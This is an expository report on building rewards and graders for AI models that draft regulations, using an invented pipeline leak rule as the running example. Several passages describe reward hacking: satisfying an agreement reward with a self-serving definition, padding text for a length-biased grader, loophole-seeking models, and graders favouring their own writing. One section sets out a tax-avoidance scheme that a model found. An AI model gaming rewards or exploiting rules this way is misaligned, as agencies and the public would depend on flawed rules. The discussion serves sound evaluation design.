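Software engineers check a program with unit tests, which are small cases with known inputs and an expected result. A drafter can test a rule the same way, even without turning it into code. The table lists five invented leaks to try on the sentence "A pipeline operator must report a leak within 24 hours of discovery," with the earliest and latest deadlines that a reasonable reader might work out for each.

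| What happens | Earliest deadline | Latest deadline |
|---|---|---|
| The operator's engineer sees gas escaping at 9:00 on Monday. | Tuesday 9:00 | Tuesday 9:00 |
| A contractor mowing the pipeline route for the operator smells gas at 9:00 on Monday and tells the operator at 15:00. | Tuesday 9:00 | Tuesday 15:00 |
| A sensor alarm sounds at 2:00 on Monday, and a crew confirms the leak at 11:00. | Tuesday 2:00 | Tuesday 11:00 |
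| A neighbour leaves a phone message at 20:00 on Sunday, and staff play it at 10:30 on Monday. | Monday 20:00 | Tuesday 10:30 |
| A sensor alarm sounds at 2:00 on Monday, the operator sends nobody, and a routine survey finds the leak three weeks later. | Tuesday 2:00 | About three weeks later |

The draft makes clear when to start counting only in the engineer's case. Readers will disagree about whose knowledge counts as the operator's in the contractor's case, and about how sure the operator has to be in the case of the confirmed alarm. The ignored alarm is the most worrying case, because if the draft is read as starting the count later, an operator gains three weeks by not looking.

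The real US rule does better because its clock starts at "confirmed discovery", for which a preliminary evaluation can be enough. It still leaves room for dispute, but over narrower questions. If these leaks were all large enough to report, an operator who ignored a clear alarm would be late. The case of the confirmed alarm would depend on how much the sensor data showed at 2:00. The definition doesn't make clear whether the contractor's knowledge at 9:00 counts as the operator's.

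The cases expose the gap without anyone judging the policy, but filling in the expected answers requires a policy choice. Choosing 9:00 or 15:00 for the contractor decides whether the operator bears the risk of a slow phone call. The official who asked for the rule could make these choices before drafting starts, and anyone could then check a draft against that part of the official's intention. But an answer key can also be wrong if its author misses an ambiguity in the text. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) examined this problem in a benchmark for AI agents, where unclear policy text can make a reasonable action look like the agent's mistake.

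### Measuring disagreement

A single model is bad at detecting ambiguity because it tends to pick one meaning and present it confidently. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) describes an American judge, Newsom, who consulted a model about the ordinary meaning of "landscaping". When asked whether installing a trampoline counts as landscaping, a model gave an unqualified yes, but it gave the opposite answer under other prompts.

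Using many readers helps. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, ask a group of readers how a rule applies to a set of cases. If a share p of them think the rule allows what happened, the disagreement on that case is

4 × p × (1 − p)

which is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when the group splits evenly. The rule's score is the average over the cases. (They ask each reader both whether the rule permits the case and whether it prohibits it, so an undecided reader counts as half a vote.)

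Suppose the operator reports each of the first four leaks at 10:00 on Tuesday, and ten readers decide whether it complied. All ten would find the operator late in the engineer's case, which scores 0. If six find that it complied in the contractor's case, five in the sensor's and one in the neighbour's, those cases score 0.96, 1 and 0.36. The average across the four cases is 0.58, which is useful only for comparing drafts on the same cases with the same readers. The individual scores show which cases a drafter should fix first.

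Finding human readers for every draft would be slow, so Dong and colleagues tested simulated ones. They wrote 20 university speech policies, from vague to precise, and had 30 American adults apply each of them to 20 real controversies. They also had a model judge cases while playing different people. The human and simulated readers' rankings of the policies by ambiguity had a correlation of 0.48, where 1 would mean identical rankings. This is a moderate correlation, and the test covered only one subject area. Asking a model directly how ambiguous each policy was worked much worse. On another set, built to include decisive-sounding policies that divide readers, direct ratings put the policies in nearly the reverse of the intended order.

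Some evidence suggests that clarity scores can predict real disputes. Dong and colleagues cite work by Hall and Paschal in which a model scored the clarity of prediction market contracts, the written terms under which people bet on events. Given one contract that later ended in dispute and one that didn't, someone using the scores would pick out the disputed one about three times in four.

He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, used disagreement as a reward. They began with 56 rules from the principles that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models, and asked five other models whether a range of chatbot replies complied. For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the scenarios. He and colleagues then trained a small model to rewrite the most contentious rules. A judge model read each rewrite in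 twelve ways, based on methods that courts use to interpret statutes, and the reward was

(1 − β) × agreement + β × closeness to the original wording

where β sets how much the original wording counts. They also tried repeated prompting without training. The best rewrites cut disagreement to nearly zero on 5,000 new scenarios.

One original rule required a reply to "discourage and oppose" torture. Under the rewritten rule, a reply only "must not promote or condone" it. Average disagreement fell from 0.265 to 0.027, and most of the seven people who reviewed the rewrites saw no substantial change in meaning. But a reply that never mentions torture satisfies the new rule and arguably breaks the old one. In a regulation, this change would replace a duty to act with a duty to refrain, and an official would want to know about it.

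Reducing disagreement does not always improve a draft, because a general word can cover equipment that nobody has invented yet or let an inspector make allowances for an unusual site.

### Searching for loopholes

A loophole can be harder to spot than an ambiguity, which makes readers disagree, because everyone may agree on what the text permits without noticing what follows from it. Tax advisers look for loopholes professionally, and *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) tested whether models could do the same. Its Shelter Check dataset describes 36 real tax-avoidance schemes step by step, and an expert spent at least nine hours preparing each description.

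Given the facts, the goals and the relevant law, OpenAI's o1-preview produced a working scheme for 11 of the 36 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 for seven. One of o1-preview's schemes appears to be new. An investor holds most of a fund that has placed two opposite bets. The fund sells the losing bet, the other members pay in more money so that the investor's share shrinks, and the fund then sells the winning bet in the same tax year. In a made-up example, the investor takes 90 per cent of a $1 million loss and 10 per cent of a $1 million gain, which leaves $800,000 in net losses to deduct even though the fund broke even.

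The models were worse at recognising schemes that fail. Blair-Stanek and colleagues replaced one step in each scheme so that the scheme could not work, then asked newer models whether it was viable. OpenAI's o3 accepted 12 of the 36, Google's Gemini 2.5 accepted 14 and Claude 4 accepted 20. An agency that used such a model to audit a draft might learn of a real gap, but its lawyers would also have to rule out plausible schemes that do not work.

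*Legal Zero-Days* (Sadler and Sherburn, 2025) studies undiscovered legal flaws that can disrupt a government as soon as someone notices them. For example, Australia's constitution has barred dual citizens from parliament since 1901. In 2017 people realised that sitting members were affected, the deputy prime minister had to resign, and the disruption lasted about 18 months. To test models, lawyers planted flaws in real statutes. In one, they narrowed definitions in ways that still matched ordinary English, but the statute no longer covered conduct that should be illegal. A defined-terms check would pass that text, because every term has a definition and the statute uses it consistently. The best of six models found the planted flaw 10 per cent of the time, with a margin of error larger than the score.

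Later work had much more success by letting a model try repeatedly. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) took 32 real sets of rules whose loopholes the authorities had later closed, and removed the fixes. They trained a model to get the best result it could in a simulation of each old rule, without telling it to look for loopholes. Each time a strategy succeeded, they patched the rule so that the model had to find another. The model rediscovered 61 per cent of the loopholes, and 91 per cent of its strategies matched a real fix. The loopholes are public, so its training data may have included descriptions of some of them.

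The untrained model, sampled the same number of times, found 54 per cent of the loopholes. An agency could therefore get much of the benefit without training a model to exploit its rules. Sadler and Sherburn counted only one planted flaw per statute, while Liu and colleagues gave credit for any known loophole over many attempts, so the higher scores do not show that models improved sixfold in a year. Repeated search still looks like a practical way to audit a draft if a lawyer reviews the results, but it cannot certify that a draft is safe. In the simulations, the model often found subtler loopholes after new patches were added.

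### What could serve as a reward

The errors best suited to this are those that a lookup or an attempted edit can reveal: cited sources that don't exist, cross-references that point to provisions that don't exist, and amendments that can't be applied to the current text. Tests can also catch wrong deadlines if an official has supplied the expected answers and the draft's rules are reliably translated into code. A program can easily run all of these checks thousands of times.

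These checks would work better as conditions for passing than as a source of points. If every valid citation earned a point, a model could raise its score by adding unnecessary citations. Averaging the results would also be a mistake, because it can hide a serious defect. *Beyond Accuracy and Surface Fluency* avoids this by giving each contract clause the score of its worst defect. Under that rule, its AI graders found only 24 per cent of clauses ready to use, though fewer than one in a thousand fell into the worst category.

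The checks that require interpretation, such as whether a source supports a sentence or a statute grants a power, are better used as warnings to a reviewer. Their errors would otherwise become part of what the model learns. A reward for agreement among readers is risky for a different reason, because it can be satisfied by a bad definition. A model could add this to the leak rule:

> "Discovery" means the time at which the operator's manager signs a finding that a leak has occurred.

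All five test cases now have a clear answer, and readers would have little to disagree about. The operator can also put off its deadline for as long as the manager declines to sign. A loophole search would probably catch that, so the model might try again:

> An operator must telephone the agency within one hour after a leak alarm sounds or anyone working for the operator sees, smells or hears of escaping gas.

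This version gives one deadline in every case, stays within the one-hour cap and gives an operator no advantage from ignoring an alarm. But a two-person rural utility with a faulty sensor would have to call the agency every time the sensor went off, perhaps several times a night. The agency would take calls about every trace of gas while someone reporting a rupture waited. The inspector in the earlier example wanted the clock to start at the first credible sign of a leak. The word "credible" would prevent most of those calls, but readers would disagree about what it covers, so a reward for agreement would push the model to leave it out.

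The preamble could also pass even if it omitted a study showing that false alarms slow down emergency crews. A citation checker tests only whether each cited study exists and supports the sentence that relies on it.

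## Can experts, or AI graders standing in for them, score drafts?

Experts catch many mistakes that a lookup can't. An experienced pipeline lawyer, for example, would probably notice that a preamble had left out the study on false alarms, and would object to a rule that required operators to telephone the agency about every trace of gas. But experts are expensive, they disagree with each other, and training a model takes more grades than an agency's staff could supply. AI graders are cheap enough to supply the rest, if their grades measure the same thing as the experts' grades.

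### The Congressional Research Service test

One large test of expert grading involved summaries of bills. The Congressional Research Service (CRS), which does nonpartisan research for Congress, writes the summaries that appear on Congress.gov. The twelve analysts who do this work can't keep up. Thousands of bills get a late summary or none, according to First Branch Forecast's *Mix and Match*, so CRS tried having language models write them. CRS director Karen Donfried told a House committee in June 2026 that the agency had tested six models on about 1,000 bills, and that less than 3 per cent of the summaries met its standards for accuracy, coherence, relevance and objectivity (FedScoop, *CRS tried to use AI*, 2026).

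The public details don't support a verdict on AI in general, though some committee members took this as one. The acting Librarian of Congress, whose institution includes CRS, put the total at 3,000 summaries (Newlen (2026), in *Statement of Robert R. Newlen*). Six models summarising 1,000 bills each would have produced 6,000, so each bill got about three summaries on average, and different models may have worked on different bills. Fewer than 90 summaries passed, and Newlen does not break that figure down by model. If one model wrote 500 of the summaries and accounted for nearly all the passes, its pass rate could have been close to 18 per cent.

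The models were also old. According to First Branch Forecast, Donfried's written testimony dated the testing to fiscal 2024, which ended that September, though FedScoop describes it as running over two years. CRS used the free versions of popular products. Newer versions would almost certainly do better, and CRS and the Library plan to test this in fiscal 2027 with ChatGPT, Claude, Google's AI, Perplexity and Microsoft Copilot.

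A strict pass mark probably also explains part of the result. CRS employees judged whether each summary was good enough to publish. In April 2024, halfway through the fiscal year of the test, CRS was still working out what accuracy and performance to expect from machine-written summaries (Newlen, 2024, *Statement of Robert Randolph Newlen*). A publishable summary also has to explain how the bill would change existing law. If a bill strikes "one hour" from a statute and inserts "24 hours", the writer has to look up the statute to find out what would change from one hour to 24.

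A low pass rate is more likely when a summary must meet four separate standards. Suppose a summary has a 40 per cent chance of meeting each standard, independently of the others. Its chance of meeting all four is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or about 2.6 per cent. Real failures would tend to occur together, so this calculation is only a rough guide, but it shows how a model could do moderately well on each standard and still fail nearly every time.

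The time an analyst needs to repair a failed summary would be a more useful measure than the pass rate. A summary with one wrong date and one that misreads the whole bill both count as failures, but the first might still save the analyst an hour. Donfried told the Committee on House Administration that CRS had since broken the job into steps, and that AI could help with an early one, identifying which bills are about to reach the House floor.

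Summaries of bills are easier to grade than draft regulations because a reviewer can check each sentence against the bill. A draft regulation has no original to check against, so its reviewer has to compare it with the statute, the evidence, the official's wishes and other rules the agency could have written. Reviewers of drafts will therefore need more time and will probably agree less often.

A pass rate as low as 3 per cent would also make pass-or-fail grades a poor training signal. In one common method, the model writes several answers to the same prompt, and training pushes it towards those that score above the batch's average. If each draft has a 2.5 per cent chance of passing and the model writes eight, about 82 per cent of batches will contain no passing draft. Every draft in those batches gets the same score, so the model learns nothing from them. For the feedback to be useful, a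 nearly finished draft has to score higher than a hopeless one, even if both fail.

### Scores, choices and rubrics

The simplest way to score a draft is to give it a mark out of ten. This is quick, but one reviewer's six may be another's eight, and the mark doesn't show the reviewer's reasons.

Asking reviewers to choose between two drafts removes the effect of harshness, because a strict reviewer and a lenient one can still prefer the same draft. But each reviewer has to read both drafts, and the choice can be hard to interpret. If one draft defines "discovery" well and the other sets a lawful deadline, the choice doesn't show which of these mattered to the reviewer.

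A rubric records the reasons for a score. *Automatic Legal Writing Evaluation of LLMs* (Pires, Malaquias Junior and Nogueira, 2025) builds a benchmark from the detailed rubric for Brazil's bar exam. In the exam's second phase, candidates write a legal document and answer four questions. Examiners receive a model answer and a table of points. One criminal law question asks what happens to a sentence when the convicted person dies. A candidate earns 0.20 points for the principle that punishment does not pass to anyone else, 0.35 for concluding that death ends the punishment, and 0.10 for citing any of several acceptable provisions.

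This table settles most, but not all, of what examiners might disagree about. To learn how examiners apply it in practice, Pires and colleagues used online material, mostly videos, by legal experts, exam-course teachers and successful candidates. They then told their AI grader, for example, that a sound argument should keep its points even if it cites the wrong article.

The exam board can write such a table because it chose the question with an answer in mind. An agency would have to write a new one for most rules. This invented rubric for the leak rule shows where the trouble would start:

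| What the draft does | Points | Would the inspector and the utility adviser agree? |
|---|---|---|
| Stays within the one-hour cap where the statute applies | 3 | Yes |
| Uses terms as the existing rules define them | 2 | Yes |
| Names the office to call | 1 | Yes |
| Starts the clock at the first credible sign of a leak | 2 | No |
| Gives small utilities longer to report minor leaks | 2 | No |

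The rubric confines the disagreement between the two reviewers in the earlier example to its last two rows, and the official can resolve it there before anyone grades a draft. The points are also a policy choice, since raising the last row from two to five would push a model towards exemptions for small utilities. Hu and colleagues point out that rubrics written by experts are hard to extend to large datasets, and this one would be useless for a rule on airline medical kits. A model in training may also learn to satisfy a rubric's wording without serving its purpose.

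Some public bodies and research centres have graded regulatory work for years, mostly the analysis behind rules. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, ran a Regulatory Report Card that scored US agencies' analyses of major proposed rules on 12 criteria, each worth up to five points. The European Union's Regulatory Scrutiny Board rates the European Commission's impact assessments as positive, positive with reservations or negative. Britain's Regulatory Policy Committee judges whether a department's assessment is "fit for purpose".

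These grades could help train a model to write the cost-benefit part of a preamble. They are much less useful for the rule itself, because a careful analysis can accompany a badly worded rule. The criteria can also favour one view of regulation. One of Mercatus's criteria was how well an agency had identified a systemic problem for its rule to solve. This makes sense when the agency chose to regulate, but Congress had already imposed the one-hour limit on reporting pipeline accidents, whatever the agency thought of the problem. A measure of how much graders disagreed before discussing an assessment matters a great deal for training, but the European and British bodies each publish only one collective opinion per assessment.

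### Edits as training data

Lawyers who review drafts already provide another kind of feedback by correcting the text. An agency could keep each AI draft with the version its lawyer approved. Engineers could then train a model to imitate the approved version, or use the pair as a record of which text the lawyer preferred. Neither method requires extra grading from the lawyer. Edits also tell engineers more than a score would, because they show what a better sentence looks like.

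Suppose a lawyer receives the invented leak sentence, "A pipeline operator must report a leak within 24 hours of discovery," and returns this:

> An operator must telephone the agency about an incident no later than one hour after confirmed discovery.

Removing "pipeline" follows house style, since the surrounding rules cover only pipelines. Changing "leak" to "incident" brings in a defined term, but it also drops smaller leaks from the rule, which the official may not have wanted. The one-hour limit is compulsory for incidents. "Confirmed" gives operators time to verify an incident, and "telephone" specifies how they must report it. A model trained on the pair would learn all of these changes, but the pair doesn't show which ones the law required and which the lawyer merely preferred. The model might therefore put a one-hour limit in a rule about something else.

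The lawyer could add a short label to each edit, such as "legal error", "unclear", "style" or "policy", in a few seconds while the reason was fresh. Engineers could then train on the legal corrections and either exclude the policy changes or use them only for drafts written for the same official.

Missing edits are harder to interpret. A lawyer may leave a paragraph alone because it is right, or because there was no time to check it. If training treats every untouched sentence as approved, it rewards the model for mistakes that nobody noticed, and there will be more of these when reviewers have less time. Recording which passages the lawyer checked would reduce this problem.

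The edits may also become less informative as AI drafting spreads. TaxProf Blog argues that expert staff who spend their time checking AI text for invented facts and errors have less time for substantive contributions. Their edits would then mostly fix citations, including many errors a program could have caught. An expert drafter's most valuable work may leave no edits. When Ward Hussey questioned congressional staff about what they wanted a tax bill to do, their answers shaped the text before there was a draft to correct.

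An agency also has to keep the first draft. If the Transportation Department follows its seven-day deletion rule, it will often keep the lawyer's finished text but lose the instruction the draft was meant to follow and the draft itself, which is half of the training example.

### The cost of a reliable grade

In statistics, reliability measures how consistent graders are. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the drafts. The rest is noise from the graders, who may be harsh, tired or distracted. Reliability ranges from 0, when all the variation is noise, to 1, when none of it is.

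Averaging several graders' scores cancels some of the noise. If one grader has reliability r, the average of k similar graders has reliability

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

This is the Spearman–Brown formula. Take an illustrative reliability of 0.4 for one expert. With five experts it becomes

5(0.4) / (1 + 4(0.4)) = 0.77

If each expert spends four hours on a draft and costs $150 an hour, five experts cost $3,000 per draft. Grading 10,000 drafts this way would cost $30 million and take 200,000 hours, or about 100 lawyers working full time for a year. The House drafting office has 78 lawyers, according to The Next Web, and they already have other work. Reaching a reliability of 0.9 would take 14 experts and cost $8,400 per draft.

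Engineers could train a separate model to predict experts' scores using one grade per draft instead of five, because some of the noise in single grades would cancel out across thousands of drafts. For the same money, it may be better to grade 10,000 drafts once than 2,000 drafts five times. The five-person panel is more useful for the smaller set of drafts used to test the finished model, where each score has to be trustworthy on its own.

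The formula also assumes that graders differ only by chance, but the inspector and the utility adviser differ because they want different rules. The inspector gave the leak sentence a four and the adviser gave it an eight, so a panel of four such inspectors and one such adviser would average 4.8, and a panel of one inspector and four advisers would average 7.2. Either panel could reproduce its average very consistently. Hiring more graders from the same background would only give a more precise measure of what people with that background prefer.

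An agency would do better to average the scores only where the experts are trying to answer the same question, such as whether a definition matches the statute. It could keep the two groups' scores separate on how much time an operator should get to report, and let the official choose between them.

### AI graders

AI graders are far cheaper than experts. Pires and colleagues used OpenAI's o1, a model from late 2024, to mark other models' answers to the Brazilian bar exam. Testing one model took 189 gradings and cost $50 to $55, or about 28 cents per grading. At that price, five gradings for each of 10,000 drafts would cost $14,000. A regulation with its preamble is much longer than an exam answer, but even at a hundred times the price, the gradings would cost less than a twentieth of the $30 million for experts.

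Pires and colleagues tested whether o1 marked like a human examiner by giving it three exam scripts that successful candidates had posted online. The table shows the total marks out of ten, where six is a pass.

| Script | Human examiners | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal law | 10.00 | 9.80 |
| Civil law | 6.10 | 7.50 |
| Labour law | 8.15 | 8.15 |

Three scripts are too few to establish the strong correlation that the paper reports. The labour law totals were identical only because differences between the AI grader's marks and the examiners' cancelled out. The AI grader gave the candidate's legal document 0.40 more than the examiners did and two questions 0.10 more each, but it gave the last question 0.60 less. A model trained on the marks for each question would have received different feedback from the AI grader than from the examiners.

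The civil law script is more worrying, because it was close to the pass mark and o1 was 1.4 points more generous. In the same study, o1 gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a pass on all 21 exams it marked. If it had been equally generous each time, five of those passes should have been fails. The three candidates in the comparison had all passed, so it can't show whether o1 recognises failing answers, which a drafting model would produce in large numbers during training.

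Human marks also contain error. If a single examiner's reliability were 0.4, even an AI grader that always found the true quality of an answer would correlate at only 0.63 (the square root of 0.4) with that examiner's marks. Brazil's points table should make its examiners much more consistent than that, but some of the gap on the civil law script may still be the examiner's error.

Other models made cruder mistakes. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, gave 2.00 points on a question worth 1.25 and added up another set of marks wrongly. These faults are easy to fix, because a program can check the limits and do the addition. Giving the grader the relevant law also helps. Pires and colleagues cite earlier work on Korean legal questions in which an AI grader with access to legal documents caught factual errors that it missed without them.

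A Romanian study comes closer to regulatory drafting. Romanian bills have an official explanatory memorandum, which serves some of the same purposes as a US preamble. In *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?*, Lucau and Voicu (2026) gave six models a description of the legal changes in each of 15 proposals and asked for the most likely memorandum. Each model wrote five memoranda per proposal, for a total of 450. An AI grader compared each one with the official memorandum and scored its arguments, facts and overall closeness from one to five.

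Claude Haiku 4.5 and two versions of GPT-5 averaged between 4.63 and 4.64 for closeness, while three of Meta's Llama models averaged between 3.75 and 4.00. The grader could separate the two groups but made few finer distinctions. It never gave less than a three, and it gave one Llama model exactly four for its arguments in 97 per cent of cases. That score would be nearly useless as a reward for training that Llama model, because almost everything it wrote would get the same score.

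Longer texts also got higher scores. The correlation between length and closeness was 0.56, so length could account for about 31 per cent of the variation in scores (0.56 squared). The better-scoring models wrote between 5,500 and 8,600 characters, and the others about 3,000. The longer texts may have covered more of the official arguments, but the study has no human scores for the same texts, so it can't separate the effect of content from that of length. In either case, rewarding a drafting model with this grader's scores would encourage longer preambles.

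The grader's scores did reflect one important weakness in Claude Haiku, which made the right kinds of argument but filled them in with invented article numbers and wrong dates. Haiku scored 4.45 for its arguments and 4.09 for its facts. A single score for closeness hid this weakness almost completely, because Haiku was level with both versions of GPT-5 on it. An agency should therefore keep the factual score separate and have a program look up the article numbers.

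AI graders also tend to favour their own writing. Lucau and Voicu cite earlier research that found this, so they used a separate model as the grader. If a model had to choose between its own draft and the lawyer's corrected version, it might choose its own, and the training would teach it to undo the lawyer's corrections.

Using a different company's model reduces the risk, but models trained on much of the same text may make the same errors, and averaging their scores doesn't remove those. One of five human experts might remember that small utilities use contractors to answer the phone at night, whereas five copies of one model will probably all leave it out.

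### What closeness to an official text measures

The Romanian study treats the official memorandum as the right answer, and many legal benchmarks treat other reference texts the same way. Hu and colleagues describe the usual measures, which compare the wording or meaning of a model's output with the reference. These measures are attractive for training because governments have published decades of official documents, and a program can make the comparison in a fraction of a second.

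Comparing words alone is inadequate for a rule. If "must" is changed to "may" in the leak sentence, 11 of its 12 words still match, a score of 92 per cent, but the operator no longer has to report anything. More sophisticated measures turn each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and compare the lists. In the Romanian study, one such measure had almost no correlation (−0.04) with the AI grader's closeness scores. It ranked GPT-5-chat first and GPT-5-mini last, although the grader rated them equal.

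An AI grader can recognise the same argument in different words, but its score measures how well the model predicted the official explanation. Prediction was easiest where the explanation followed a standard pattern. Proposals that carried out EU directives or made procedural changes averaged 4.53 for closeness to the official explanation, while one that set aside money for a particular religious institution averaged 3.93. The models had no way to infer the politics behind that proposal, so they gave plausible general reasons.

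A plausible general reason could do real damage in a US preamble, because a court reviews the reasons an agency gives, and those should be the reasons it acted on. A model that sees only the rule and writes a likely justification may score well for closeness to the official text even if nobody at the agency considered that justification. The official text may also be incomplete, for example because it omits a cost. A model that pointed out the cost would gain nothing and might lose marks for departing from the original.

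For example, a model trained to match the 2011 version of the real pipeline rule would have learned to leave out a fixed number of hours. A better draft, with the one-hour limit that Congress soon demanded, would have scored worse.

Closeness is more useful when a later decision has largely fixed the content. If an official has approved a detailed policy outline, a grader can treat it as the official's instructions, check a new draft against them, and list what is missing.

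### Testing the grader first

Before using an AI grader on thousands of drafts, an agency could compare it with experts on a few hundred. At $3,000 a draft, a panel of five could grade 200 for $600,000. On the illustrative figures above, the panel's average has a reliability of 0.77, so even a perfect AI grader would reach a correlation of only about 0.88 with it. A correlation near 0.88 would be very good, provided the 200 drafts included plenty of bad ones. The agency should compare scores on each part of the rubric separately, since a grader might match the experts on clarity but not on legal authority.

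Lawyers' edits would provide a second, cheaper test. The agency would select edits that corrected a definite legal error, show the grader the unlabelled versions from before and after each edit, and ask which is better. It would then swap the order and ask again, since AI graders can favour an answer because of its position. A grader that often chose the uncorrected version would be unfit to train a drafter, even if its average scores closely matched the panel's.

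Finally, someone could take a sound preamble and add two pages that repeat its reasons in different words. An expert would lower the score or leave it unchanged. If the AI grader raised the score, the agency would know that a model trained on that grader would learn to pad its preambles.

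## Can public comments supply the grade?

An agency that publishes a proposed rule gets free reviews of it through public comments. Some commenters know things that a panel of lawyers would not, such as who answers the phone at a small gas utility at night. There are also many comments. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) collected 42.3 million that people and organisations sent to 44 US agencies between 2016 and 2026.

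### What a comment contains

Suppose the pipeline regulator publishes the hypothetical 24-hour leak rule. It defines a "leak" as a release too small to count as an incident, so that the one-hour cap does not apply. A control-room engineer writes that sensors on older lines cannot detect leaks that small, so the preamble's assumption that an alarm will usually reveal them is wrong. A trade association predicts thousands of reports about trivial leaks. A law firm argues that the statute gives the agency no power over one type of pipe the rule covers. Another 5,000 people send the same two sentences asking the agency to be tough on gas companies.

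The engineer's comment is the most useful for training because someone can check whether the preamble is wrong. A lawyer can assess the legal objection, though only a court can settle it. Nobody can test the trade association's forecast until the rule has been in force for a while. The 5,000 messages show what their senders want but identify no mistake in the draft.

Different groups tend to raise different kinds of point. When Spangher and colleagues used language models to label what commenters argued, 63 per cent of industry's arguments were mainly economic and 67 per cent of law firms' were mainly legal. Labour unions raised safety most often, at 39 per cent. If no union comments on a rule, a developer who trains a model on the comments may miss many of the safety objections.

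US law also treats a checkable point differently from a show of support. Agencies' duty to answer significant comments grew out of court rulings that began in the 1970s, according to a review of rulemaking research by Yackee (2019). The duty applies only to comments that meet what the Supreme Court called "a threshold requirement of materiality", so an agency would probably have to answer the engineer's letter but not the 5,000 messages.

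Agencies do not decide rules by counting the comments for and against them, because Congress has told agencies which factors to consider and because commenters are not a representative sample of the public. The political scientist Steven Balla says in E&E News' *Inside the oil industry's efforts to sway regulatory comment periods* that agency decisions "are not exercises in vote counting". Officials still cite the count when it supports their position. In 2015 the head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) told the Senate that 87.1 per cent of more than a million comments supported its proposed rule on protected waters. About 90 per cent of the comments came from organised campaigns.

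The legal scholar Nina Mendelson argues that agencies should take such comments seriously as expressions of democratic preference, since many rules depend on values as well as facts. Her argument about what officials should weigh is reasonable, but a rule can be badly drafted even when the policy behind it is popular.

### Whose comments change rules

Businesses have the best-documented influence. In a 2006 study of more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001, Yackee and a co-author found that business commenters influenced the content of final rules and other commenters did not. Businesses also had more influence when they made up a larger share of the commenters.

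Businesses write a large share of the comments too. The Center for American Progress cites a study of EPA air-toxics standards in which industry supplied 81 per cent of comments and public interest groups 4 per cent. Another study, of 90 EPA rules on toxic substances, found that regulated firms sent the vast majority of detailed comments and dominated the informal meetings with officials (*Judicially Enforced Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking Systematically Biases Results in Favor of Regulated Firms*, The Regulatory Review).

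This influence could mean that firms know more about their own equipment, or that they can afford to press their case harder. Yackee reports evidence that officials pay more attention to technical arguments than to moral or personal ones, and warns against treating influence as proof that business has captured an agency. In a study of 36 Transportation Department rules, business groups influenced some but did not dominate. A developer who used influence to measure quality would have to assume that the better-funded commenters were also right.

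Mass campaigns have less visible effect than comments from organisations. In *Lost in the Flood?*, Balla, Beck and colleagues examined 1,049 campaigns on 22 EPA rules, along with 417 comments from companies and other organisations. Where its response documents identified individual comments, the EPA mentioned about four-fifths of each kind at least once, but it mentioned the average organisation's comment 14 times and the average campaign three times. Balla and colleagues also coded whether each final rule had become stricter or more lenient in up to five respects, including deadlines and reporting. On average, the outcome matched 42 per cent of an organisation's requests and 26 per cent of a campaign's.

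That gap doesn't show that campaigns are useless. It lost statistical significance in one of three regressions. Regulated companies and their associations wrote 81 per cent of the organisations' comments, while groups that wanted stricter rules ran most of the campaigns, so it is hard to separate the effect of a form letter from the effect of its sponsor. Political allies may matter as well. *Policy Influence* finds that lobbying coalitions succeed more often when they mobilise more members of Congress, who side disproportionately with private interests.

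Newer studies use language models to examine individual requirements. Fan and Yao (2026), in *Who Gets Heeded?*, split EPA rules into 12,243 separate duties and matched 70,075 comments to them. The EPA revised 69 per cent of the duties that five or more commenters had addressed, and 51.5 per cent of the rest. Within a single rule, however, the difference was too uncertain to distinguish from zero, so controversial rules may change more throughout. Whether commenters supported or opposed a duty made no clear difference either. The EPA revised 62 per cent of duties that at least one commenter opposed and 68 per cent of those that at least one supported.

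Commenters addressed only 684 of the duties. Even if the EPA had revised all of those, about 89 per cent of its revisions would have been to duties that no comment in the sample addressed. The true share may be lower, because more than half of EPA comments arrived only as attachments, and Fan and Yao recovered just a sample of them. They also cite Love's study of 854 federal rules, which found that about two-thirds of the time when agencies cited a comment, they did not change the rule's text in response.

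*DOCKET* reports more encouraging results. Of the matched comments, 11 per cent had supplied wording that went directly into the final rule where an agency modified a provision, and 26 per cent had done so where it added a new one. But those percentages cover only provisions that changed, so they do not show how often a comment leads to a change.

### The proposed rule as the worse draft

One training scheme would avoid grading by treating each proposed rule as a worse draft and its final version as a better one, on the theory that the agency learned something from the comments in between. Engineers would fit a reward model that scores the final version higher, then train a drafting model to write rules that the reward model scores highly. The Federal Register already contains thousands of pairs of proposed and final rules.

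In the leak rule example, the agency proposes 24 hours, operators object, and the final rule sets 72 hours. The reward model learns to score 72 hours above 24.

The change would correct a mistake if the operators had sent repair records showing that a crew often needs two days to dig down to a small leak and find its source, and that reports made sooner were usually wrong. It would be a concession if they had sent no records, threatened to sue, and persuaded several members of Congress to call the head of the agency, who gave way to save a more important rule on inspections. The two drafts contain the same words in either case, so a model trained on them cannot learn the difference, just as it cannot from a lawyer's unlabelled edits.

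Adding the preamble would be of limited help, because a court expects the agency to give reasons for the change in either case, and a lawyer defending the concession would probably cite how long it takes to dig.

Disputes of this kind are common. Among the comments on deadlines that Balla and colleagues studied, 67 per cent of campaigns wanted tighter deadlines, while organisations asked for extensions in 66 per cent of their comments.

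The final version may also reflect pressure from inside the government. Yackee describes research on rules that interest groups lobbied about during OIRA's final review for the White House, after the comment period had closed. The content of those rules changed by an average of 18 per cent during the review. A new president can also take office between the proposal and the final rule. A developer using pairs from the past decade would mix revisions from four administrations, some with opposing goals.

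Nobody seems to have published a drafting model trained on such pairs, but *DOCKET* contains much of the raw material. It aligns about 163,000 proposed provisions with the final text in 6,954 rulemakings. Agencies kept 49 per cent of the provisions unchanged, modified 8 per cent and dropped 43 per cent. Spangher and colleagues built the dataset to study comments and to test comments written by AI, and they don't claim that the human commenters were right.

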